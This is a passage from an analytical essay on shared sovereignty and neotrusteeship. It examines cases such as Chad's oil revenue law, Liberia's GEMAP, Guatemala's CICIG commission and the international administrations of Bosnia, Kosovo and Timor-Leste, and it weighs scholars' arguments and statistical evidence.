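This arrangement was stable, but it would be hard to call it fair. The test covers only people who can upset a deal, and the Ottoman subjects who paid the salt tax could not. Krasner offers a second, more attractive source of stability. If a shared institution works well, the people who benefit will defend it, as savers might defend a central bank that has ended inflation. An arrangement that lasts for this reason is much more plausibly in the population's interest than one that lasts because the government needs its next loan.

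### How free the consent is

A government that signs a shared-sovereignty agreement because it is bankrupt or under siege has consented in law, though it may have had no tolerable alternative. Krasner accepts that leaders might share sovereignty under duress, but replies that the arrangement would still have to become self-enforcing to survive. That doesn't settle whether the outsiders have any right to their powers. In other work Krasner separates contracts from coercion and from imposition, in which the target is so weak that it can only comply, but many real agreements are hard to assign to one of these categories.

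Whether a state is coerced into sharing sovereignty depends largely on who made the alternative so bad. The Ottoman government had borrowed too much, and lenders who refused it new money took nothing that belonged to it. Greece was in a worse position after it lost a war with Turkey in 1897. It had to pay an indemnity before Turkish troops would leave its territory, and it could borrow the money only by letting six powers control some of its revenues. Krasner's import ban also looks more like coercion than like refusing a loan, because it would take away a market that oil producers now have. He could answer that the oil belongs to the population, so a ruler who sells it for himself loses nothing he was entitled to. That is a good answer to a corrupt ruler, but the ban would also hurt an honest government that wanted to run its own budget.

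It also matters who consents. *Governance Delegation Agreements* (Matanock 2014) reports that when the Solomon Islands invited an Australian-led mission to restore order in 2003, its parliament approved the enabling law unanimously and a survey found 94 percent support. Few governments that share sovereignty can show such broad consent. A president who took power by force can sign away powers that his people never gave him, although he may also be giving up his own chance to steal from them.

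A state's consent to share sovereignty is more genuine if it can leave the arrangement, but the arrangement is then less reliable. Solomon Islands' parliament could end the regional assistance mission there by majority vote. For a lasting arrangement, Duruigbo, following Krasner, would allow termination only if every party agrees or the parties have met clearly specified conditions. Such a clause would reassure investors and donors, but it would bind a later parliament to an agreement an earlier cabinet signed in a crisis.

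### Chad's oil money

In the 1990s outsiders had nearly all the leverage over Chad, a poor, landlocked country. Geologists had found about 900 million barrels of oil near Doba, in the south, and the only way to sell it was to build a pipeline of more than 1,000 kilometres through Cameroon to the sea. Exxon, which led the oil companies, would not go ahead without the World Bank. The companies wanted protection against expropriation and criticism from human rights groups, while the Bank wanted to prove that a badly governed country could use oil to reduce poverty.

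In January 1999 Chad's parliament passed a revenue law that met the Bank's conditions. Gould and Winters (2012), in *Petroleum blues*, describe how it worked. Royalties and dividends went into a Citibank escrow account in London, which the Bank could freeze. After payments on debt, the law divided the money as follows:

1. Ten percent went to a Future Generations Fund, for the time when the oil had run out.
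2. Of the remainder, 80 percent went to priority sectors such as health, education and rural development.
3. Five percent of the remainder went to the Doba region.
4. The government could spend the last 15 percent of the remainder as it liked.

The government could therefore spend only 13.5 percent of this money as it chose. But the law did not cover taxes on the oil companies, and these taxes later brought in a substantial part of the total. A nine-member Chadian committee, the Collège, oversaw the spending. Five members came from the state and four from unions, religious groups and other private organisations.

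Krasner called the arrangement an "anemic" example of shared sovereignty because the one foreign body it created could only advise. Stronger proposals had failed when some members of the Bank's board objected, including those who represented African states. But Krasner understated the Bank's power over the account. The Bank could stop all the royalties at once, though this power was clumsy, since no foreigner could refuse to pay a single inflated bill.

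President Idriss Déby began trying to gain influence over the Collège before much money had arrived. He put his brother-in-law in charge of the central bank, which had a seat on the Collège, and replaced the head of the supreme court, in violation of the constitution. By 2004 he had influence over most of the Collège's members. It still reported overpricing and a lack of competitive bidding that year, but it had no power to make the government act. The pipeline was finished a year early, and oil began to flow in July 2003, well before Chad had the auditors and officials that the Bank was paying to train.

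By late 2005 Déby faced mutinies in the army and a strike by unpaid civil servants. He asked for more of the oil money, and parliament amended the revenue law without the Bank's agreement. The Bank froze the account and suspended its other loans to Chad. In April 2006 rebels attacked the capital, and later that month the oil minister threatened to shut off the oil within three days unless the Bank released the money or the companies paid the treasury $125 million directly.

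The Bank gave way in a July 2006 memorandum that let Chad spend oil money on the "governance and justice" sectors, which meant soldiers and police. The Future Generations Fund and Doba's share were eliminated. In exchange, Chad promised more oversight and support for the Collège, but the Collège stopped reporting on the budget in March 2007. In September 2008 Chad repaid the Bank's pipeline loans early, and the Bank withdrew from the project. The repayment cost about $66 million, or about 5 percent of the $1.2 billion Chad earned from oil that year.

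Clausen and Attaran (2011) conclude in *The Chad-Cameroon Pipeline Project* that the poor had not profited from the oil. They write that the Bank's projects in Chad also ended early, but Gould and Winters count seven still running in August 2010, with only one new project approved since 2007. If Gould and Winters are right, Chad kept some of its other help from the Bank even after breaking the deal. Chad's annual military spending rose from about $14 million in 2000 to $315 million in 2009.

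### How the bargaining power moved

The contract stopped enforcing itself because each party's alternatives changed once the pipeline was in the ground.

| Party | If the deal had collapsed in 2000 | If it had collapsed in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Chad's government | No pipeline and no oil income | Frozen royalties and no new loans, but still taxes on the oil companies and interest from Chinese investors |
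| Oil companies | Free to invest elsewhere | A finished pipeline that they could not move |
| World Bank | Free to refuse its money | Loans already paid out and a very public failure |

Economists call this an obsolescing bargain. Investors can set terms before they spend their money but quickly lose that power afterwards. Déby also used this against the companies. In 2006 he charged Chevron and Malaysia's Petronas more tax and collected an extra $450 million. Both companies knew that Chinese firms would gladly replace them.

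His government's weakness also helped him. France and the United States did not want it to fall to rebels from Sudan, and American companies had a 65 percent stake in the oil. Both governments apparently pressed the Bank to settle. To keep punishing Chad, the Bank had to be willing to let the regime collapse, which its most powerful members would not accept.

Clausen and Attaran ask whether the Bank made mistakes that a better contract would avoid, or whether imposing a spending plan by contract was itself a flawed idea. Duruigbo blames the weak form of shared sovereignty the Bank chose, and wants oil companies and local communities to have a larger role. Gould and Winters doubt the result could have been very different. The Bank might have insisted on honest institutions before the oil flowed, but its charter limits interference in politics, and they think no African leader would have accepted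 such terms.

The doubters have the better case. Krasner's trust would improve on the Chadian law, because directors could refuse individual payments and foreign courts could punish companies that bypassed them. But Chad's money was already in London, and the World Bank used its legal power to freeze it. The Bank still lost, because the government controlled the wells and could threaten to close them. A trust would face the same threat, and an import ban by Western democracies would matter less to a country that could sell its oil to China or India.

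A contract between unequal parties therefore has to allow for the weaker one getting stronger. The outsiders should keep back something that the government will still want years later, rather than hand over everything of value at the start and rely on the government's gratitude or the wording of a law.

### Liberia's second signature

Liberia's donors had an arrangement similar to shared sovereignty. A 2003 peace agreement ended the civil war and set up a transitional government of former warring factions and their rivals. Its officials stole heavily from public funds, so donors demanded control over the money. In September 2005, a month before elections, the transitional government accepted the Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program (GEMAP).

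Under GEMAP, foreign financial controllers worked in Liberia's central bank and in the state enterprises that earned most of the revenue, such as the main port, the airport and the petroleum company. Major payments needed signatures from both a controller and a Liberian manager. The controllers could block one dishonest payment without stopping the others, which the World Bank could not do in Chad. Donors had also wanted foreign judges, but dropped the idea after the Liberians objected.

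Consent was weak at the start. An unelected government signed GEMAP because donors threatened to withhold support, and the winner of the election, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, inherited it. Sirleaf, a former finance minister who had worked at the World Bank and the UN, could have fought the programme, but she kept it and used it. GEMAP became much more voluntary under her than it had been when her predecessors signed it.

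Government revenue more than doubled in the programme's first few years. The controllers deserve part of the credit, but peace, economic growth and a president who wanted cleaner accounts would have raised revenue anyway, and nobody can separate these causes with confidence. The programme wound down as Liberia moved towards having $4.6 billion of foreign debt cancelled, which creditors agreed to in June 2010. Expelling the controllers would have put that relief at risk, so the government had a strong reason to cooperate until the end.

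Liberia's government had less reason to keep up the same discipline afterwards. Corruption remained a major complaint throughout Sirleaf's twelve years in office. In 2019 an investigation found that the central bank, where a foreigner had once countersigned payments, had ordered new banknotes without proper approval from the legislature. Ciorciari counts GEMAP among the ventures that delivered useful services for a time, but finds that such gains rarely lead to lasting reform.

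### Guatemala's commission

The International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) worked on prosecutions instead of payments. Guatemala's civil war had ended in 1996, but criminal networks with roots in the wartime security forces still had allies in the police and courts. Guatemala's Constitutional Court rejected an earlier plan that would have let foreigners prosecute on their own authority. The government and the UN then negotiated a weaker version, which Congress ratified in August 2007.

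CICIG could investigate these networks and join Guatemalan prosecutors in bringing cases, but it could not prosecute alone. It also trained a special unit of prosecutors, proposed laws and identified corrupt officials for discipline. It had about 200 staff, and foreign donors funded its budget of roughly $20 million a year. Its mandate ran for two years at a time. Ciorciari remarks that few if any of its foreign sponsors would have tolerated outsiders with such powers at home.

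Matanock reports that 63.6 percent of the cases CICIG co-prosecuted up to early 2011 ended in conviction. In 2008, only 2.1 percent of murder cases with charges ended in conviction. CICIG chose cases that were unlikely to succeed without it, which makes the difference more impressive, but it could also give each case far more attention than an ordinary prosecutor could.

For years the commission posed little threat to presidents, and it saved the presidency of one, Álvaro Colom. In 2009 a lawyer named Rodrigo Rosenberg was shot dead, and a video he had recorded blamed Colom. CICIG found that Rosenberg had arranged his own killing. Few Guatemalans would have believed this finding from Colom's own prosecutors.

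In April 2015 CICIG and the attorney general's office exposed a customs fraud known as La Línea, in which importers paid bribes to avoid duties. President Otto Pérez Molina had been reluctant to renew the commission's mandate, but did so a week after the first arrests, under pressure from the United States and street protesters. By September he had resigned, and both he and his vice-president were in custody. A court convicted both in 2022.

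His successor, the comedian Jimmy Morales, campaigned as an honest outsider and supported CICIG at first. In January 2017 the authorities arrested his brother and son in a fraud case, but a court later acquitted them. In August the commission and the attorney general asked Congress to lift Morales's immunity over undeclared campaign money. Two days later he ordered the head of CICIG, the Colombian jurist Iván Velásquez, out of the country. The Constitutional Court blocked the order, but Congress refused to lift Morales's immunity.

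In August 2018 Morales announced that he would not renew the mandate, and the next month he barred Velásquez from returning from a trip abroad. In January 2019 he tried to end the agreement before it expired, but the Constitutional Court stopped him again. CICIG closed when its mandate ran out that September. By its own count, it had helped bring more than 120 cases and win about 400 convictions. Dozens of prosecutors and judges who had worked on such cases later went into exile, and some went to jail.

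This is the clearest failure of Krasner's test, because the commission's success made the agreement unstable. Earlier presidents gained foreign support and some public credit by renewing the agreement, while other people faced the investigations. Morales risked prison if he renewed it. Foreign pressure might have outweighed that risk, as it had in 2015, but Washington's support for CICIG had cooled by 2018, and Morales had pleased the Trump administration by moving Guatemala's embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. Most Guatemalans still backed the commission, but the agreement gave them no say in whether it continued.

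### The wider evidence

Matanock studies whether such agreements work more generally. She defines a governance delegation agreement as a treaty that gives a foreign state or organisation authority inside the host state for a fixed term. Under full delegation the outsiders have the final say, and under partial delegation they decide together with local officials. She predicts that both can manage simple tasks, such as winning particular court cases, but that only full delegation can restore the rule of law, because that requires so many police, prosecutors and judges to work together.

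Her statistical test uses UN peacekeeping missions that had the host state's consent. It pairs each of fifteen cases that had such a mission with a similar case that did not, all from civil wars that paused for at least a month between 1990 and 2003. War resumed in four of the fifteen cases with missions (27 percent) and nine of the fifteen without (60 percent).

This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for shared sovereignty. Matanock reports the difference as statistically significant, yet an ordinary two-sided exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.14, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Governments that agree to peacekeepers may also be readier for peace than those that do not, and matching cannot fully correct for that. Many of the missions only observed a ceasefire and had little authority. Matanock acknowledges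 that the missions varied in authority, and treats the numbers as a supplement to her case studies.

The Solomon Islands is Matanock's example of full delegation. Militias had captured much of the police force and were extorting money from the treasury when the government asked for help. The mission brought more than 2,000 people to a country of under half a million, and the mission's police answered to their own commanders. Recorded homicides fell from 17.6 per 100,000 people in 2003 to 4.3 in 2004 and stayed low until at least 2008. The source of the figures changes in 2004, the year the drop appears, but Matanock checked that the two sources were comparable, and surveys and falling child mortality also suggest that conditions improved.

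Australia offered Papua New Guinea a similar arrangement, but politicians there resisted and the courts struck down the foreigners' legal immunity. A smaller programme put Australian officials in posts where they shared decisions with local officials, and homicides did not fall noticeably. Matanock attributes the contrast to how much authority the foreign officials had. But Papua New Guinea had almost six million people and received a far smaller mission, so police numbers and funding could explain much of the difference.

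Guatemala is her other case of partial delegation. She compared its homicide rate up to 2011 with those of El Salvador and Honduras and found no clear effect. The International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, later estimated that reforms linked to CICIG had prevented more than 4,500 killings in the decade to 2017. Partial authority may take longer to show results.

In *External Actors, State-Building, and Service Provision in Areas of Limited Statehood*, Krasner and Risse (2014) draw on Matanock's work to argue that contracts are more likely to succeed than imposed rule, because local leaders have at least agreed to the terms. They add that leaders accept deep delegation only when they have no other option. Together with Matanock's results, this implies that governments strong enough to bargain get agreements that achieve less than those signed by governments least able to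 refuse.

Ciorciari studied six ventures in detail, including GEMAP, CICIG and the Special Court for Sierra Leone, and drew on more than 150 interviews. He finds that sharing sovereignty works when local leaders, foreign partners and the public have compatible aims. Good results then win public support, which protects the venture from politicians who would like to weaken it. Most agreements begin without compatible aims, as grudging compromises with vague terms that each side interprets differently. Outside pressure can make a reluctant government comply only for a while. The government keeps its right to withdraw, and can use it more easily as the state recovers and foreigners lose interest.

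The Solomon Islands came closest to the favourable case, but even there the gains depended partly on the foreign mission's presence. Four years after the mission left in 2017, rioters burned much of the capital's Chinatown, and the prime minister asked Australia to send police again.

In Chad and Guatemala, presidents gained the power that the outsiders lost. Ordinary Chadians gained no more control over the oil when the World Bank left, and Guatemalans lost a prosecutor that most of them wanted to keep. Both agreements gave the people they were supposed to restrain the right to renew or end the arrangement. A parliament or court with a say in ending the agreement could check this power, as Guatemala's Constitutional Court did for a few months, but only if it is independent of the president. The countries that most need outside help seldom have such institutions.

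## Neotrusteeship

Shared sovereignty requires a government that can sign the contract, and in 1992 Somalia had none. Rebels had driven out the dictator Mohamed Siad Barre the year before and then fought each other for the capital while people starved. That winter Gerald Helman, a retired American diplomat, and the lawyer Steven Ratner proposed in the magazine *Foreign Policy* that the United Nations become a guardian for such countries. They called this conservatorship, after the arrangement in which a court appoints someone to manage the affairs of a person who cannot manage them alone.

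The scheme had three levels, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *World Grapples With 'Failed Nation-States'* (1992). A government that was badly weakened but still in place, such as Georgia's, would get UN help with its work. In a country like Cambodia, UN conservators would take over some of the government's responsibilities. Somalia would come under full trusteeship. Helman and Ratner argued that a state's collapse harmed its neighbours as well as its citizens, through refugees, war and instability.

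Their threshold was based on a state's capacity rather than its conduct. It was easy to apply to Somalia but much harder to apply to a government that still ran half its ministries. Funding was also a problem. The UN expected its work in Cambodia to cost over $1.5 billion in two years and was already struggling to pay for it.

### The bar in the Charter

The UN already had a trusteeship system, which had supervised eleven territories, mostly former League of Nations mandates. One was southern Somalia, which Italy governed as trustee from 1950 to 1960. But Article 78 of the Charter excludes any territory that has become a UN member, because relations among members must rest on sovereign equality. Somalia joined in 1960, so it could not return to trusteeship.

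Gordon (1995), in *Some Legal Problems with Trusteeship*, looked for ways around this. A state might accept trusteeship voluntarily for a fixed period. The Security Council might find that its collapse threatened the peace, or outsiders might intervene on humanitarian grounds. Lawyers might also argue that a state had disintegrated so far that it had become a non-self-governing territory again. Consent is the simplest option, but in the worst cases there is no government to give it. The last option requires someone to declare that a state no longer exists, and Gordon asked whether a "failed" state is one that has ceased to function or merely one that functions badly. She concluded that sovereignty and self-determination still appeared to rule out trusteeship in its original form.

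In practice, governments found legal grounds for international administration outside the old trusteeship system. Bosnia's wartime leaders accepted an international official with wide powers in the Dayton peace agreement of 1995. In 1999 the Security Council used its Chapter VII powers to put UN missions in charge of Kosovo, then legally part of Yugoslavia, and East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975. The International Peace Institute's *You the People* places these missions in a series that includes earlier UN operations in Namibia, Cambodia and eastern Croatia.

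Lawyers and historians have resisted calling this trusteeship. The Institut de Droit International (2019), an association of international lawyers, accepts that the logic is similar but thinks it too simple to apply the same rules, because UN administrations have had varied aims, including independence, reintegration and ethnic reconciliation. Lemay-Hébert (2026), in *Countries under Trust*, argues that the mandates and trust territories were hardly international, because European governments kept control of them.

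Both are right about the differences, but one difference counts against the newer missions. The Charter requires a trustee to promote self-government or independence, and it allows the Trusteeship Council to receive petitions from inhabitants and visit the territory. An administrator governing under a Security Council resolution has no such duty and is subject to no such oversight unless the resolution includes them.

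### A cost that strong states share

The political scientists Fearon and Laitin named the practice and gave it its fullest defence in *Neotrusteeship and the Problem of Weak States* (2004). They begin by noting that George W. Bush's advisers had complained about American soldiers taking children to kindergarten in Bosnia, yet within three years of his taking office American soldiers were building kindergartens in Afghanistan. They thought this was more than a reaction to the attacks of September 2001, because the main dangers to strong states now came from disorder in poor countries, which could spread terrorism, refugees, disease and drugs.

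Fearon and Laitin use a simple model to explain why no strong state wants to repair a weak one alone. Suppose a collapse would cost each of *n* strong states an amount *b*, and repairing the country would cost *c* in total. If *c* is greater than *b* but less than *nb*, no state gains by paying for the whole repair, but all of them gain by splitting the bill equally. For example, if ten states each stand to lose $3 billion, none will spend $12 billion on a repair, but each would be better off paying $1.2 billion. The states still have to agree on the shares, and each would prefer the others to pay more.

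In this model, a collapse matters to outsiders mainly because its effects cross borders. Fearon and Laitin also mention humanitarian pressure, but observe that great powers had not put their own soldiers at serious risk unless a war threatened their region or seemed to involve terrorists or weapons of mass destruction. A long war in a remote country may kill many people and still produce a small *b*, so outsiders may be least likely to provide a trustee where people need one most.

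Fearon and Laitin's wider premise, that nuclear weapons and trade had removed most of the military danger among the great powers, has become less plausible. Russia has since invaded Ukraine and the rivalry between the United States and China has sharpened, which makes joint action through the Security Council much harder. The UN has not taken over the government of another territory since 1999.

### How it differs from empire

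Fearon and Laitin also called neotrusteeship "postmodern imperialism", because foreigners again control politics and basic economic functions in poor countries. They saw two main differences from earlier imperialism. Several governments, international bodies and private aid groups govern a neotrusteeship together with local institutions, usually with an international mandate, whereas an imperial power guarded its monopoly over a colony. Neotrustees also want to leave as soon as they can, while imperial powers expected to stay indefinitely.

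They attribute the change to the motives of powerful states. Nineteenth-century powers took territory partly because they feared that a rival would take it first. A modern power gains little by annexing a ruined country, and it can buy raw materials without governing the place they come from.

The trustee's wish to leave is the more important difference for the people under foreign rule, but it is only an intention, and those people have no way to enforce it. Neotrusteeship fits Fearon and Laitin's own definition of imperialism, which is formal rule by one polity over another whose people are not expected to become full citizens of the ruling polity. It would be excluded only if the definition also required an intention to stay.

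### Why missions grow

Peacekeepers often arrive to monitor a ceasefire and end up running a country. Fearon and Laitin blame this "mission creep" on a mistaken theory of civil war in UN doctrine, which assumed that peace depends on settling political differences. In their study of 161 countries since 1945, however, poverty, a large population, recent independence and mountains predicted where civil wars broke out. In these conditions, a small guerrilla band can hold out against a weak army and police force. Ethnic diversity, inequality and lack of democracy did not predict civil war once Fearon and Laitin controlled for income.

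They don't conclude that grievances are irrelevant. Their measures of grievance may be poor, and grievances may be too common to distinguish the countries that fight from those that don't. But if state weakness keeps wars going, peacekeepers who go home after a peace deal and an election will leave behind a government that still can't police the countryside.

The pattern Fearon and Laitin found among UN missions fits this. Missions grew or got stuck where the state could barely function, as in Somalia, Sierra Leone, Haiti and Kosovo. They grew little where the state had kept working through the war, as in El Salvador, Guatemala and Cambodia. Fearon and Laitin sorted these cases after the event, so the pattern is suggestive but not a proper test.

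A UN panel led by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi reported in 2000 that missions often received tasks far beyond their resources. Politics at the UN widened this gap. Fearon and Laitin infer that permanent members of the Security Council sometimes wanted to look active in a crisis without risking soldiers, and could blame the UN if a mission failed. The Secretary-General also had reason to understate what a mission would need, hoping the Council would enlarge it once it was plainly failing.

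### Recruiting and coordinating the trustees

By 2004 rich countries paid for most UN peacekeeping while poorer ones sent most of the troops. Fearon and Laitin thought this arrangement sensible but inadequate where the state had collapsed, because many of the poorer countries' armies lacked equipment and training. They wanted a major power or a body such as NATO to lead, with other countries' battalions doing specific jobs under its direction. In Sierra Leone, a floundering UN mission recovered after British troops took the lead.

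The states most willing to volunteer are those with something at stake, usually neighbours or former colonial powers. India's representative at the UN complained that successful peacekeeping needs neutral countries, and that regional powers are often part of the problem. Fearon and Laitin accepted the concern but thought a leader with a stake was better than none. Their own examples show the risk. Nigerian peacekeepers looted Sierra Leone, and Australia, which led the force in East Timor, had a claim to oil under the sea between the two countries. According to a former Australian intelligence officer, Australian agents bugged the new country's cabinet office in 2004, during negotiations over that oil.

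A lead state would also help with coordination. One American officer counted 458 registered private aid organisations in Bosnia in 1999. In Somalia in 1992, aid groups paid ransoms for kidnapped staff, and warlords spent the money on weapons they used to obstruct the aid. The American ambassador and the head of the charity CARE dealt with this partly by holding daily meetings between soldiers and aid workers. Fearon and Laitin wanted such meetings to be standard, but did not think the UN could command a mission in a collapsed state. Troops lent to the UN also take orders from their own governments, and the UN cannot easily mediate after fighting one faction.

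### Immunity and accountability

A foreign force that hunts militias and polices towns will sometimes abuse people. In 2002, several UN police officers in the Balkans turned out to be running a prostitution ring that held women and underage girls as slaves. The Trusteeship Council had overseen the earlier trustees, but by 2004 it was unclear who oversaw the new ones.

Fearon and Laitin saw why it was hard to hold peacekeepers accountable for abuse. Governments are already reluctant to send soldiers, and fewer will do so if foreign courts can try them. Full immunity would attract more volunteers but leave the people they govern without a remedy against abuse. In 2002 the United States demanded that its peacekeepers be exempt from the International Criminal Court, and the Security Council granted a one-year exemption and renewed it once. Jean Arnault, a senior UN official in Afghanistan, suggested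 prosecuting only the gravest crimes, but Fearon and Laitin doubted that anyone could easily separate these from lesser crimes during an insurgency.

As a compromise, Fearon and Laitin proposed that abuses be exposed but not prosecuted. The lead state would report to committees of the General Assembly, which could use UN investigators to publicise abuses. Countries that supplied troops would have priority for seats on these committees. Fearon and Laitin gave no comparable place to the inhabitants, who have the most to complain about.

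Their model was Georgia, where UN observers monitored Russian-led peacekeepers in the breakaway region of Abkhazia. They thought this scrutiny had already led Russia to give up its hopes of taking Abkhazia from Georgia, though they noted that the observers depended on the Russians for protection. In 2008 Russia fought Georgia and recognised Abkhazia as a state. In June 2009 it vetoed the renewal of the observer mission, which had power over Russia only as long as Russia tolerated it.

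In Kosovo, exposure won limited redress from a trustee that does care about its reputation, the UN. After the war of 1999, the UN mission housed displaced Roma families in camps on land contaminated with lead, where some stayed for years. In 2016 an advisory panel that the mission had set up found that the mission had violated the families' rights, and recommended compensation. The UN expressed regret and opened a voluntary fund for community projects, but did not compensate the families individually.

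### Why a ruler may not want a stronger state

Fearon and Laitin call the search for an exit strategy "delusional" if it means handing all security over to local authorities by a date in the near future. Trustees have no reliable theory of how to build a working state, and their presence may discourage the people who would have to build it.

A president whose hold on the capital depends on foreign troops is safer with a weak army for as long as those troops stay. If he trains an honest and capable army, the foreign troops can leave, and he loses their protection. The new army may also produce officers who can overthrow him. Zalmay Khalilzad, Bush's envoy to Afghanistan, warned of "security welfare states". When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, foreign grants were paying for about three-quarters of Afghan public spending, and the army that the United States had spent twenty years building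 had collapsed within weeks. The collapse fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because corruption and the American decision to leave also contributed.

The proposed remedy is to make the rebuilt state gradually pay for its peacekeepers. It would work in steps:

1. The peace agreement or UN mandate says that the country will start paying at a reasonable date, after basic security and trade have returned.
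2. Until then an institution such as the World Bank lends the money.
3. The government learns to collect taxes, partly to meet this bill.
4. Its leaders see that they could keep the revenue if their own forces replaced the foreigners.
5. Taxpayers, who now see where their money goes, press the government to spend it well.

Host states had shared the cost of UN missions before. Cyprus began paying a third of the cost of its UN force in 1993, and Kuwait paid half the cost of the mission on its border with Iraq. Both could afford this far more easily than Congo could. Fearon and Laitin reply that even Somaliland, a breakaway part of Somalia with no recognition and little aid, ran effective institutions on taxes from the camel and goat trade and on money from Somalis abroad.

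Fearon and Laitin admit that it sounds callous to tax people who have just survived a war, but they argue that rich countries will not pay enough and that the inhabitants gain most from order. Another objection is that nobody may have the authority to accept such a debt on the country's behalf. They think the UN can help produce a plausible government through elections or negotiation, but that government would then be agreeing to pay the foreigners who helped create it.

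Fearon and Laitin do not consider that the remedy also changes the trustee's incentives. They rely on cost to make neotrustees want to leave. Once the country covers that cost, a lead state with its own interests has less reason to go, and oversight of the trustee becomes even more important. The scheme could also tempt a government to dismiss its peacekeepers too early to save money. Fearon and Laitin were right about the ruler's incentives, but a bill would correct those incentives only if somebody other than the trustee fixed its size and end date.

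Fearon and Laitin doubted that full sovereignty was the right goal for places such as Bosnia and Kosovo, where people disagreed about the state's borders. Authority might instead pass to a state embedded in many international organisations, which would keep monitoring its politicians and deter a return to war. National government would then matter less to people than local and European institutions.

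### Bosnia, Kosovo and Timor-Leste

The longest of these arrangements is in Bosnia. The Dayton agreement left the country with a weak central government over two largely self-governing parts, one of them mainly Serb. It also created a High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the peace. At a meeting in Bonn in December 1997, the governments backing the agreement endorsed his power to impose laws and dismiss officials who obstructed the agreement.

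High Representatives used these "Bonn powers" hundreds of times. They imposed a common currency, a flag, and car number plates that did not reveal the driver's ethnic group, which made it safer to travel. Left to themselves, Bosnia's leaders would probably have blocked many of these measures for years. But the powers also let those leaders avoid compromise. A politician could refuse a sensible law, let the High Representative impose it, and then campaign against foreign interference. Fearon and Laitin describe a similar incentive when outsiders provide soldiers rather than laws.

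Officials dismissed by Bosnia's High Representative had nowhere to appeal. In June 2004 Paddy Ashdown, then High Representative, removed about sixty Bosnian Serb officials in one day, mainly for failing to catch suspected war criminals. Bosnia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 that dismissed officials must have an effective remedy. Ashdown's successor had a mandate to build the rule of law, but in 2007 he overrode the ruling with an order that barred challenges to the High Representative's decisions without the High Representative's consent.

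Foreign governments planned to close the Office of the High Representative in Bosnia in 2007, but they postponed this and in 2008 set five objectives and two conditions that Bosnia must meet first. One condition is that those governments judge the situation satisfactory. In 2025 a Bosnian court convicted the Serb leader Milorad Dodik of defying the High Representative, Christian Schmidt, and Dodik lost his post as president of the Serb part of Bosnia. Russia had never accepted Schmidt's appointment. At the start of 2026, thirty years after the war, the office was still open with its powers intact, and Bosnia had not met all the objectives and conditions.

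In Kosovo, the UN mission began with all legislative and executive power and control of the courts. It handed over much of this to elected institutions before independence in 2008. NATO troops have stayed. Belgrade and many Serbs in the north still reject the state, so the dispute that made foreign rule necessary continues, though most of that rule has ended.

East Timor, now Timor-Leste, looked like the great success of neotrusteeship. In August 1999, 78.5 percent of its voters chose independence from Indonesia. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then destroyed much of the country, until an Australian-led force arrived and the UN took over the government. The UN administrator, Sérgio Vieira de Mello, held powers as wide as those of his counterpart in Kosovo, but the resistance leaders he worked with all shared the UN's goal of independence. When they complained about having too little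 authority, he formed a cabinet in 2000 with as many Timorese as foreigners. Timor-Leste became independent in May 2002.

| | Bosnia | Kosovo | Timor-Leste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Peace agreement of 1995 | Security Council, 1999 | Security Council, 1999 |
| Outsiders' strongest power | To impose laws and dismiss officials | Full government at first | Full government |
| Local agreement on statehood | Little among the leaders of the three main peoples | Albanians in favour, most Serbs against | Large majority in favour |
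| End of outside rule | Still open at the start of 2026 | In stages, 2008 to 2012 | May 2002 |
| Later security | Foreign troops remain, no return to war | Foreign troops remain, periodic clashes in the north | Crisis in 2006, peaceful since foreign forces left in 2012 |

Two years after independence, Fearon and Laitin called Timor-Leste an anomaly because foreigners seemed able to leave a place that had started with almost no state. They attributed this to its small size and united independence movement. In 2006 the army dismissed nearly 600 soldiers, fighting broke out between soldiers and police, and about 150,000 people fled their homes. Australian troops returned, and a new UN mission stayed until 2012. The trustees had left before the army and police could be trusted not to fight each other, much as Fearon and Laitin's general theory would predict.

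Timor-Leste asked for help in 2006 as a sovereign state. Its prime minister, Mari Alkatiri, resigned during the crisis, but Timorese politicians went on governing while foreign police patrolled the streets. The country has since been at peace and has changed governments through elections, and in 2025 it joined ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. An early exit by foreign administrators, with the possibility of a return, served Timor-Leste better than indefinite supervision has served Bosnia. This lesson is hard to apply elsewhere, because most Timorese agreed on what their country was.

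### The statistical evidence

Three cases are too few to show whether trusteeship builds stronger states. David Lake and Christopher Fariss attempted a broader test in *Why International Trusteeship Fails* (2014). They matched countries under trusteeship with similar countries that were not, and measured state capacity by the provision of public services. They found no evidence that trusteeship led to greater capacity or better services.

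Lake and Fariss had expected this result, because a trustee and the local politicians each pursue their own interests. Krasner and Risse summarise the difficulties that Lake and Fariss identify: foreigners upset the local balance of power, their voters at home tire of paying, and the population may care little about a UN mandate. A trustee that succeeds, for example by running good clinics, may also make the government that follows it look worse.

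The failure to detect an effect deserves weight, but trusteeships are so few that a modest benefit would be easy to miss. According to Krasner and Risse, the data also include peacekeeping missions that had the host's consent, many of which never governed anything. The measure of capacity is doubtful too. Another study in the same journal issue found that, outside rich countries, a state's strength has a surprisingly weak relationship to the services people receive, because charities, companies and foreign agencies provide many of them. A trustee could therefore improve a police force or a tax office without changing the figures on health or water.

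Some studies are more favourable. In the comparison of consent-based missions discussed above, Matanock found that war resumed less often where peacekeepers were present. Fearon and Laitin cite Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis, who found in 2000 that UN peacekeeping improved the chances of stability and democracy after civil wars. These results are compatible with Lake and Fariss's, since keeping two armies apart is much easier than creating an honest tax office. Taken together, the studies give fair support for sending peacekeepers but weak support for letting foreigners govern.

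Krasner and Risse add that people may accept a trustee they did not choose if it has expelled a foreign ruler. This helps explain the case of Timor-Leste, where the 1999 intervention did so. People are less likely to accept a trustee that has removed a government with substantial local support, as the United States did in Afghanistan.

### The objection from equality

Robert Jackson, who described the new states of Africa as "quasi-states", opposed reviving trusteeship even if it achieved everything its supporters hoped for. In *The Global Covenant* (2000), he defended a society of states in which independence does not depend on good government and each people is responsible for its own political failures. William Bain developed the objection in *Between Anarchy and Society* (2003). He argued that trusteeship divides the world into peoples who can govern themselves and peoples who cannot,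 and lets members of the first group decide what is good for the second. In his view, even a kind and competent trustee treats its wards as inferiors, so trusteeship is wrong even when its results are good.

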